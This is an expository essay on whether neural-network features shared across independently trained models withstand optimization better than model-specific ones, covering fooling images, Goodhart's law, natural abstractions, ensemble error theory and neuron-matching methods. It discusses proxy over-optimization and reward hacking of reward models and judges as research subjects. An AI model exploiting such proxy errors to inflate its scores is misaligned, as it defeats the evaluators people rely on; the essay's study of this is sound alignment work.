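# Testing whether features shared across AI models withstand optimization better than model-specific ones

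## The question and the ideas behind it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives a score to each category on a fixed list, such as apple, school bus or starfish. Anyone with access to the network can also search for a picture that makes one of those scores as high as possible. A picture found this way for "apple" may look like colored static to people, and a second classifier trained on the same photographs may give it a different label.

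Many of the intermediate quantities that one network computes have close equivalents in separately trained networks, but many others don't. Perhaps the shared quantities recur because they correspond to something real. If so, a search that maximizes them should go wrong less often than one that maximizes quantities specific to one network. Nobody has settled whether that is true, and researchers designed most of the relevant experiments to answer other questions.

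### How the search works and how it fails

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the standard search, activation maximization. Write a(x) for the activation of one chosen unit when the network receives image x. The network's weights stay frozen. The search starts from a random image and repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the activation:

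xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size, and the search stops when the activation reaches a threshold or the steps run out. The search adjusts the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. Their example maximizes the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the image classifier AlexNet. CaffeNet classifies the finished image as a bell pepper, although a person sees only high-frequency noise.

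A *feature* is a quantity computed inside a network, such as one neuron's activation, that responds to some property of the input. The bell pepper output counts as one. A *shared feature* has a close counterpart in other independently trained models, according to a stated matching rule. A *model-specific feature* has no close counterpart under the same rule. The *proxy score* is the learned quantity that the search maximizes. The *target score* is the quantity we actually care about, measured independently of the proxy. For the pepper, that might be the share of people who say the picture shows a pepper. A *spurious solution* has a high proxy score and a low target score. Independence matters because if other classifiers' scores were used as the target, shared features would look good almost by definition, since they are identified by their agreement with other models.

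Spurious solutions are easy to find. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a network trained on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) to score images, repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring ones and mutating them. When they mutated pixels independently, the median confidence across classes reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. A second method, which built images from regular, repeating patterns, reached a median of 88%, about the same as real photographs, in 5,000 generations.

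Most people would not recognize the patterned images without knowing the label. Once told, they can often find a fragment of the right thing. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange against the blue of water. An image scores well if it contains whatever separates its class from the other 999, and red stitching can do that even when the image shows no ball.

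The same experiments also tested the images on a second network. When the two networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved against the first. Both were at least 99% confident on only 6% of the images. Agreement on the label dropped to roughly 20% between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

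These numbers count against the simplest version of the idea. The "baseball" outputs of two ImageNet classifiers are about as shared as features get, since both networks learned them from the same labels and they respond to much the same photographs, but they still disagree on optimized images. However, the labels forced the networks to learn similar outputs. A feature that several networks learn without being trained to might withstand optimization better.

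### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). People now apply the term to any metric that is optimized so far that optimizing it further stops helping or starts doing harm.

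For the classifier, the regularity is that photographs with a high pepper score usually show a pepper. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten photographs will very probably get a pepper. A search that can set every pixel produces images unlike photographs, and the regularity does not hold for them. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that proxies that look roughly fine at first break down under a lot of optimization pressure.

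One remedy is to restrict the search. The experimenter can penalize images that are too jagged or too extreme in color, or search only among images that an image-generating network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues report that both methods make the results far more recognizable. The improvement comes from the restriction, because the feature is as exploitable as before and the search can no longer reach the images where it fails. So a comparison of shared and model-specific features means little unless both searches run under the same restrictions.

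### Why shared features might be different

The reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

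Wentworth's stock example is a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. Any tiny uncertainty about where the balls started grows until their exact positions are unpredictable. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and anything that tries to predict the box from outside has little else to learn. Different learners agree in this case because the box's own dynamics leave only one good summary.

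A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), gives this a mathematical form. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions. First, for someone who knows the variable, one part of a system gives no further information about the other parts. Second, one can still work out the variable when any single part is missing. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. The paper proves that they are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that two agents with the same predictions can translate the variable from one agent's terms into the other's. It also gives an informal reason to expect real systems to use such variables, which is that they are the smallest variables that suffice for prediction and they remain usable when an individual input fails.

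Together with Goodhart's law, this leads to the conjecture that optimizing features shared across models should produce fewer spurious solutions than optimizing features found in only one model, because shared features correspond to things in the world.

Wentworth came close to saying this in the comments under the 2021 post, hoping for precise specifications of human concepts that "wouldn't be prone to goodhart". An AI told to put a strawberry on a plate would then produce an actual strawberry on a plate, though it might still cause damage that the specification doesn't rule out. A commenter objected that "concept" can mean either the model of a strawberry that someone carries around or a pointer to actual strawberries, whatever further study of them reveals. The pointer might withstand optimization, but the carried model is "eminently goodhartable". This objection applies to the conjecture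 because a neuron is a carried model, a fixed function of the pixels that doesn't change with further study of strawberries.

Wentworth's best answer is probably that natural abstractions form a discrete set. For example, no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to the concept of a tree. If so, two minds that both use that concept must mean the same thing. Another commenter doubted this and expected concepts to vary smoothly with a learner's values, algorithms and training. Wentworth replied with an analogy to clustering algorithms, which place a cluster's edges slightly differently but still find the same few clusters. This is a fair account of how people manage to communicate, but it is much less reassuring about optimization, because a strong search will find those slight differences at the edges.

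Even a good abstraction fails in some cases. Ohm's law, V = IR, one of Wentworth's examples, summarizes the motion of countless particles in a resistor in one equation. A commenter pointed out that an evolutionary search for circuits in a sufficiently detailed simulator would probably exploit the cases where V = IR is wrong. The reply was that a better theory of abstraction should make such violations easy to detect. That may be true, but activation maximization has no built-in way to detect them.

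The other half of the conjecture also has a problem. Wentworth accepts that learners pick different abstractions from the available set. Islanders near the equator, for example, have no concept of snow, though snow is real. A feature found in only one network could therefore be noise, or it could be a real regularity that the other networks had no use for or no room for. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the evidence for Wentworth's idea, uses John Maxwell's distinction between two versions of it. In the "unique" version, each thing has one right abstraction that every learner converges on, while in the "useful" version there are a manageable number of good ones. If only the useful version holds, a feature's rarity is weak evidence that it is noise.

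### Convergence for other reasons

Jan Kulveit's May 2026 post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, is the most direct challenge to the conjecture. Kulveit accepts that different systems often end up with the same abstractions, but compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because they all had to move fast through water, but they also all have a backbone. Squid also live in the sea but have no backbone, and they look very different. On this view, abstractions recur when learners face similar data and pressures, and the agreement can be real and useful but still "fragile under changes in architecture, training pressure, or optimization regime".

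Kulveit objects that work on natural abstractions conflates the claim that the world supports compact summaries with the claim that many systems converge on them. Evidence for the second does not establish the first. Kulveit again uses apples as the example. Classifiers and people agree about ordinary pictures of apples, yet a barely perceptible change to the pixels can make a classifier confidently label the picture a toaster. Optimizing an image to be as apple-like as possible causes a similar divergence. Kulveit adds that classifiers that work at several resolutions at once diverge from people much less, and takes this as a sign that human-like visual concepts depend partly on architecture.

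The example shows that agreement on natural inputs can be wide and still fail quickly under search. A matching rule based only on natural inputs would miss that failure. The example does not directly test the conjecture, because it compares a network with people, and the conjecture concerns features that networks share with each other.

Several readers were unconvinced by Kulveit's distinction. One wrote that the post never made clear how features of the world differ from the abstractions that learners under similar pressures converge on. This reader thought the relevant pressures were nearly universal (predict well, and don't waste time or memory), and that a hypothesis requiring learners to share more than that would no longer be strong enough to be interesting. Another reader replied in the post's LessWrong thread that the repeated evolution of wings and the physics of flight are parts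 of the same phenomenon, because there would be no convergence to observe without the physics.

That reply shows that convergence carries some information about the world, but not how much. Sharks and dolphins share a body shape partly because both swim, but we can't tell from the shape alone which details are adaptations to water and which were inherited from their vertebrate ancestors. A search that maximizes a feature shared across models can exploit either kind of detail.

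In a longer exchange about similarity, one commenter argued that natural abstractions require a natural way of measuring how alike things are. Colors that are close together in one color system can be far apart in another, and two learners might group things the same way only because they happen to use similar measures. A defender answered that research on natural abstractions relies on information theory, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the defender's example, points drawn from two sources are warped until no clusters are visible, but they still carry recoverable information about which source each came from. The first commenter replied that nobody has yet shown that information theory picks out a privileged set of concepts. The dispute matters in practice for anyone matching features between networks, since a different measure of similarity can produce a different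 list of shared features.

An older post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, pushes the skeptical case further. It imagines two agents that flip pixels between black and white on a six-by-six grid. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. The first agent would plausibly develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim", although both look at the same grid. The post concludes that agents need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals before their abstractions match. In the first reply, a defender of the hypothesis argued that only the environment has to be similar, as long as the agents become capable enough at general tasks, and that a failure to converge across different pressures and goals would falsify the hypothesis.

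By that standard, a feature shared by two networks that differ only in their random starting weights is poor evidence about the world, because both networks were shaped by the same pressures. A feature that still appears when the architecture, training data and objective all change is better evidence, and the conjecture is most likely to hold for features of that kind.

### Two claims under one name

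"Shared features are safer to optimize" can mean two things. Suppose each of n models has its own version of a feature, f₁ to fₙ.

The *selection claim* is that, in a search on f₁ alone, f₁ is safer than a model-specific feature from the same network because it was chosen for having counterparts in other models. Those models are used only to choose the feature, before the search begins.

The *aggregation claim* is that searching on all the versions at once, for instance on their average, (f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x))/n, is safer than searching on any single version. The reasoning is that an image tuned to the quirks of one model gains little from the others, though averaging does not correct mistakes that all the models share.

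Either claim could be true without the other. A shared feature may have quirks in each network that are as easy to exploit as those of any model-specific feature, and averaging across networks could still cancel many of them. Evidence for aggregation is also much easier to find, because people build ensembles (several models whose scores they combine into one) for many practical reasons, and the results are easily mistaken for support for selection.

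The 2014 fooling-image experiments included an early test of aggregation, in which the search maximized the mean confidence of three networks, CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, it had produced fooling images with at least 90% mean confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median across classes was 65%. The single-network search had reached a median of 88%, but with 1,000 more generations, so the ensemble may have slowed the search somewhat but did not stop it. The ensemble was fairly weak, because two of the three networks were near-copies of each other and all three were trained on ImageNet. The experiment did not test selection, and a stronger ensemble would not have done so either, because a model-specific feature has no counterparts in other models to average.

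## Theory: which errors agreement between models removes

Averaging a feature over several networks shrinks the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share. Features chosen because networks agree on them can therefore still contain shared errors.

Researchers worked out most of this theory for models that grade text. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and a *judge* is a language model instructed to grade answers. The algebra only requires that several models each assign a number to the same input, so it also applies to neurons.

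### Splitting the error in two

Suppose J networks each have their own version of a feature, and write fⱼ(x) for the version in network j. If t(x) is the target score of input x, then

fⱼ(x) = t(x) + s(x) + uⱼ(x)

Here s(x) is the *shared error*, which is the same in every network, and uⱼ(x) is the *model-specific error*, which varies between networks. For the pepper feature, the shared error might be extra activation on glossy green surfaces in every network, and the model-specific error might be extra activation on a certain pattern of static in network j only.

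*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same decomposition for judges, plus a constant offset for each judge. We can ignore the offset here because it shifts every candidate's score equally and doesn't change which one wins. The scores do have to be on a common scale, so for neurons we have to rescale them first.

Now assume that both errors average zero and are independent of each other. Call their total variance σ², and call the correlation between two networks' errors ρ. The two networks have only s in common, so ρ is simply the shared fraction of the error variance, Var(s)/σ². Averaging J networks leaves s as it was and divides the variance of the model-specific error by J:

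Var(average error) = Var(s) + Var(u)/J = σ²(1/J + (J−1)ρ/J)

When four networks each have error variance σ² and their errors correlate at ρ = 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.625σ², compared with 0.25σ² if the errors were independent. The variance falls to 0.56σ² with eight networks and 0.505σ² with a hundred. Adding more networks can't lower it below 0.5σ², because half of each network's error variance comes from an error they all share.

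The *effective number of models* expresses the same thing as a count. It is the number of networks with independent errors that would do equally well:

J/(1 + (J−1)ρ)

Our four networks count as 1.6. Adding more can never bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

Measured error correlations for language models are discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A larger panel with the same mean correlation could not exceed the equivalent of about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

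Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges, made by prompting each of five small open models in two ways, were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were far more accurate, at 92% on average, but their remaining errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since errors correlated about as strongly across providers as among three of Google's Gemini models.

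The effective number measures the judges' independence, not their accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but a majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). All of these figures also come from right-or-wrong errors on fixed questions, with nobody searching for the judges' weak spots.

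### What a search can exploit

The variance of the error over typical inputs is only a starting point, because a search does not return a typical input. The easiest search to analyze is *best-of-K*, which draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. That candidate is likely to have an error that raises its score, because such errors make a candidate more likely to be kept.

Let v be the variance of the proxy's error, so v = σ² for one network and 0.625σ² for the average of our four. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's proxy score exceeds its target score, on average, by at most

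√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among all K candidates, so it is enough to bound that largest error. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponential over all K candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, each term in the sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives a bound of (log K)/λ + λv/2. The choice of λ that makes this smallest, √(2 log K / v), gives the result. The candidates don't have to be independent of each other.

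With σ = 1 and K = 32, the bound is about 2.63 for one network and 2.08 for four. Infinitely many networks would only lower it to 1.86.

Drawing more candidates can offset the benefit of averaging. The bound depends on v and log K only through their product, so the four-network average is back at 2.63 once the search draws 256 candidates instead of 32. (32 raised to the effective number, 1.6, is 256.) The ensemble keeps its relative advantage, because a single network would also do worse with 256 candidates. But drawing eight times as many candidates often takes little compute compared with training three more networks.

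The bound is also loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with Gaussian errors, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. When the target is also Gaussian, with variance 1, a direct calculation for K = 32 gives an overstatement of about 1.46 with one network and 1.01 with four. Averaging four networks therefore cuts the overstatement by 31%, somewhat more than the 21% drop in the bound.

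All this assumes that the search chooses candidates independently of the errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that use earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero, with equally light tails, given the search's history so far. Activation maximization follows the gradient of the whole feature, including the errors, so there is no reason to expect it to meet that condition.

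### Why agreement cannot reveal shared error

Under the assumptions above, the shared error cannot be estimated from how much the networks disagree. If disagreement is measured as the average squared distance between each network's score and the mean score, its expected value is Var(u)·(J−1)/J, which does not depend on the shared error. Networks with a large shared error and little model-specific error will therefore produce similar scores that are all wrong.

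Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the networks' scores can separate the target t from the shared error s. Suppose h(x) is any function that averages zero over the candidates. Replacing t with t + h and s with s − h leaves the sum t + s unchanged, so every network gives every input the same score as before. Any statistic computed from the scores is therefore also unchanged, although the target and the shared error are different.

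In the pepper example, h could be the extra activation for glossy green surfaces. Perhaps people don't count gloss as part of being a pepper, and the networks share an error. Or perhaps what we care about does include gloss, and the networks are correct. The activations are identical in both cases, on photographs and on optimized images, so testing a thousand more networks with the same s wouldn't tell us which case is true.

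*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) contains a similar result for groups of AI agents whose judgments all depend on the same internal representation. Unless that representation fully determines the right answer, adding agents cannot remove all the error, and no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

Some methods do estimate accuracy without labels, by making an extra assumption. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of an answer from things that bias many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It recovers several factors that the judges share and then has to identify which of them is quality. By default it picks the factor behind the strongest shared variation. That may well be sensible for judges, but for features it would assume what we want to test, which is whether the strongest thing networks share is the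 real thing. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default is doubtful.

An older method has the same limitation. Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) estimates a model's error rate from unlabeled data by assuming that certain quantities are conditionally independent. Shared errors could easily violate that assumption.

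The remaining option is to measure the target from outside. If that measure is noisy, every network's apparent error contains the same noise with its sign reversed, which looks just like shared error. Afrin and Shihab simulated the four-network case from above, where the average's true error variance is 0.625. Measured against a target score with noise of variance 1, the error variance appeared to be 1.626. They propose using two outside measures with independent noise, computing the errors against each, and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. The noise then cancels on average, and the simulated estimate was 0.623. For pepper images, the two measures could be ratings from two separate groups of people.

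A held-out model (one that played no part in choosing the feature or running the search) is a poor substitute for people here. If it has the same shared error s, subtracting its score from the others cancels s. This leaves uⱼ − u₀, where u₀ is the held-out model's own error. Because u₀ appears in every difference, it looks like an error the other networks share. If an optimized image fails on a held-out network, the search probably exploited a model-specific error, but if it succeeds, the image may show a pepper or the search may have exploited an error common to all the networks.

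### What selecting for agreement does

Afrin and Shihab take the set of judges as given, whereas the selection claim is about choosing a feature because it agrees across networks and then optimizing it in one of them. The calculation below does not come from a published paper, and it assumes that the target, the shared error and the model-specific errors are independent and Gaussian.

The one ingredient it needs is a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When a proxy is a Gaussian target plus independent Gaussian noise, each unit of proxy score above average comes with an expected target gain of

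Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

The rest of the proxy's gain is noise that the search happened to select.

Consider two features, A and B. Each has a target variance of 1 and a total error variance of 0.5, so they are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. A's error is mostly shared, and B's is mostly model-specific.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error variance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
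| Model-specific error variance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between two networks' versions | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Proxy gain that becomes target gain, one network | 67% | 67% |
| Proxy gain that becomes target gain, average of four | 70% | 83% |

The correlation between two versions is the variance they share, from the target and the shared error, divided by the total variance. It is 1.4/1.5 for A and 1.1/1.5 for B. A matching rule based on correlation would therefore rank A above B.

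Preferring A has no benefit in a single network, because only the sum of the two errors affects the search, and both features convert 1/1.5 = 67% of their proxy gain. Averaged over four networks, A is the worse choice because its error variance falls only from 0.5 to 0.425, while B's falls to 0.2. With unlimited networks, A would convert 71% of its proxy gain and B 91%.

The formula for the correlation shows that if the target variance and the total error variance are fixed, only more shared error can raise the correlation. So at equal accuracy, higher agreement means more shared error and therefore less benefit from averaging.

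The effect on the target score is smaller than the percentages make it seem. In a best-of-32 search on one network, the winner's target score is on average 1.69 standard deviations above a random candidate's. Averaging four networks raises this to 1.73 for A and 1.89 for B.

The condition "at equal accuracy" matters because features in real networks are not equally accurate. Suppose a feature C has shared and model-specific error variances of 0.1 each. Its versions correlate at 0.92, almost as highly as A's, so we could not tell C from A by the correlations alone. But C turns 83% of proxy gain into target gain in a single network.

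A feature's conversion rate in one network equals its cross-network correlation minus the shared error's fraction of the total variance, so the correlation is an upper limit on the conversion rate. B's rate in a single network cannot exceed 73%, whatever its shared error, while A's could in principle have reached 93%. High agreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be robust in this model.

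Picking high-agreement features therefore helps in practice if features differ mainly in their model-specific error, because the ones that agree best will then mostly be accurate, like C. If they differ mainly in their shared error, picking for agreement will mostly find features like A. Using very different networks should help, because they are less likely to all share an error that came from one architecture or dataset. This supports the earlier point that agreement between near-identical networks is poor evidence.

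All of these figures assume that every network has a version of the feature that tracks the same target. A strictly model-specific feature has no counterpart in other networks, so the ceiling does not apply to it, and its low correlation may only mean that the other networks don't track its target. If it tracks some real property as accurately as A tracks its target, it converts the same 67% of proxy gain in its own network. So under the Gaussian model, selection gives no advantage among features of equal accuracy.

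### Where the Gaussian model fails

In the Gaussian model, a higher proxy score always means a higher target score on average, though some of the optimization can be wasted. Gao and colleagues point out that their own experiments contradict this. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized answers against the small ones. As optimization continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

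They mainly blame what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes inputs outside the range in which the proxy worked well. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the search keeps lengthening answers well past the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares selecting for noise to interpolation, and leaving the familiar range to extrapolation. The 67% and 83% figures are about interpolation, whereas activation maximization, which can set every pixel, is mostly extrapolation.

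How well a proxy works under strong selection depends a great deal on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compare Gaussian errors with power-law errors, which take extreme values much more often. By their rough formulas, a proxy that correlates with its target at 0.99 remains useful under Gaussian errors even for picking the top one in 50 billion candidates. With power-law errors, it can be counterproductive to be choosier than the top 14%.

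In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a sharper version for errors that are independent of the target. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the target's, demanding ever higher proxy scores eventually gives inputs no better than unoptimized ones, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target score grows without limit. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but they say that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

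Averaging only partly protects against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the model-specific errors follow a power law in which errors above twice a given size are eight times rarer than errors above that size. The error of a four-network average then exceeds any given large size about 16 times less often than one network's error does. But the average's extreme errors follow the same power law, so a sufficiently hard search still finds them.

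Optimization can do even more harm when the error depends on the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the largest errors occur where the target is lowest, so optimization drives the target to its minimum. Image search plausibly resembles this case, because an image of static can use every pixel to raise the activation, while an image that has to look like a pepper has few pixels free for that.

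The target score can fall even without random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in small simulated environments, where the possible behaviors form a geometric shape with flat sides. If the proxy and target point in roughly similar directions, moving toward a higher proxy score at first raises both. Once the search hits a side, it has to move along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the target. The target score rose and then fell in 19.3% of the paper's experiments. Pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness, so searches for images hit boundaries too.

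Correlations measured on ordinary inputs can also fail to show how often models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them are wrong at once. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 language models were all wrong on 17 (5.2%), while a Gaussian model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. Such failures may come from shared conventions or rules of thumb. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous and truly wrong on four of 198 science questions, and each time the models had all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb.

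The conjecture could still be true if the errors have heavy tails. Under a hard search, the variance of the error on ordinary inputs matters less than the size of the errors far from the training data. Two features with the same error variance of 0.5 can behave very differently if one has a light tail and the other a heavy one. Perhaps a feature that many networks learn follows a regularity that still holds on unfamiliar inputs, so its errors stay modest there. A feature that only one network has might depend on a coincidence in its training and fail badly when the inputs change. Shared features would then be safer to optimize, even in a single network, despite being no more accurate on photographs.

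The opposite could just as easily be true, since networks with similar architectures and data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. But the two accounts make different predictions. If the Gaussian model is right, shared and model-specific features of equal accuracy should do equally well in a single network, however hard the search. If shared features have lighter tails, the two should perform similarly under a mild search, and the gap between them should widen as the search gets harder.

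## Finding shared features by comparing representations and matching neurons

Testing whether shared features withstand optimization better than model-specific ones requires a rule for matching individual neurons between networks. The most common way of comparing networks instead gives two whole layers a single similarity score, which can be high even when no neuron in either layer has a close counterpart in the other. Methods that pair individual neurons do produce features to optimize, but the neurons they select also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to whether they are shared.

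### Comparing whole layers

The usual whole-layer score is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Feed the same inputs to both networks and write each layer's activations as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Shift every column so that it averages zero, and call the two tables X and Y. The simplest version of CKA is

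CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. YᵀX has one entry for each pair of neurons, and the entry is large when the two neurons rise and fall together. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Put differently, CKA measures whether the two networks agree about which inputs resemble each other.

For example, four photographs might show peppers that are either green or red and either round or long. Network A has one neuron for color and one for shape, while Network B has two neurons that mix color and shape.

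| Photograph | A, color | A, shape | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, round | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Green, long | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Red, round | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Red, long | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Every entry of YᵀX is 2.83 or −2.83, so the numerator is 32. The denominator is also 32, so CKA is 1. B's activations are A's activations rotated by 45 degrees, and rotation doesn't change CKA. But B has no neuron for color, and no neuron in A correlates with any neuron in B at more than 0.71.

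Suppose Network C has an exact copy of A's color neuron, plus an equally strong neuron for something unrelated to color or shape. CKA between A and C is only 0.5, even though they share a neuron and A and B don't.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotation because, in simple cases, gradient descent trains a rotated layer just as it would train the original. To test how well CKA matches layers, they trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights, then checked how often each layer's highest-scoring match in another copy was the corresponding layer. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation analysis, which find the weighted sums of neurons that correlate best between two networks.

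CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Near the output, two of these classifiers agreed in only about ten directions, and the training data had ten categories. A high CKA there may reflect little more than the labels both networks learned.

The CKA score can also be misleadingly high or low. When a layer has many neurons and the experimenter has few inputs, the standard formula approaches 1 even for random, unrelated activations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this with a corrected version. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes how moving the activations for a single input in one of two identical layers can push CKA almost to 0, without making the categories any harder to tell apart.

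Agreement also doesn't measure quality. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) found that one group of networks can outperform another even when its members resemble each other less. A high CKA on photographs also doesn't guarantee that two networks ignore the same changes to an image, which matters a lot when a search makes those changes.

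### Pairing individual neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that recur across very different image networks. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Show both networks the same pictures. An image generator has activations only for pictures it makes itself, so one network in each pair was a generator, and the other received 1,600 of its pictures.
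2. Line up the activations. Each neuron produces a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, so stretch the coarser grid to match the finer one.
3. Normalize each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, over all pictures and all regions.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other.
5. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's K most correlated neurons. The paper used K = 5. Such pairs are *mutual nearest neighbors*.
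6. Repeat this for the generator and each of the other networks, and keep the generator neurons that have a partner in every one.

Of the five other networks, one trained on category labels, one on captions, and three on images alone. Each dataset typically yielded about 50 shared concepts. For the ImageNet category "tench", a fish, these included the fish itself; the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it; and outlines and shading. These are the kind of features the conjecture depends on, because the networks' training didn't require a separate neuron for shirts. The same neurons can also guide a search for images, by steering the generator toward a chosen pattern of activations.

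The networks were less independent than they look, however. Four of the five trained on ImageNet, as did two of the three generators. The paper also gives an example of a shared error. One neuron in the generator and its partner in a recognition network both respond to dogs' tongues, but in a picture of a dog with no tongue visible, both still activated where the tongue would normally be. Presumably the surroundings of a tongue predict it so well that both networks learned to respond to them. A search for images that strongly activate either neuron could exploit this error.

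The matching rule has two weaknesses. It can accept a weak match because it ranks correlations without requiring a minimum. Two neurons that correlate at only 0.15 count as a match if neither correlates more strongly with another neuron in the opposite network. The rule can also reject a good match. Suppose K = 1, and network A has two nearly identical pepper neurons while network B has one. B's neuron can pair with only one of them, so the other is labeled model-specific despite having an obvious counterpart.

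A minimum correlation avoids both problems. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons together, then averaged the difference over the four other copies. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5.

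In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in the small version. The great majority of neurons had no close counterpart even though the models shared the same architecture and data, which are about the easiest conditions possible.

Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, yet the choice changes how many neurons count as shared. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five copies of the small model at different stages of training. At the latest stage they examined, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. A neuron labelled "model-specific" may therefore have only just missed the threshold.

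### What happens in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied mutual nearest-neighbor matching, now with K = 1, to much larger networks. They paired language models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ranging from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Because different families split text into different tokens, the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that started and ended at token boundaries in both models. For vision, they paired image generators with recognition networks of roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated pictures.

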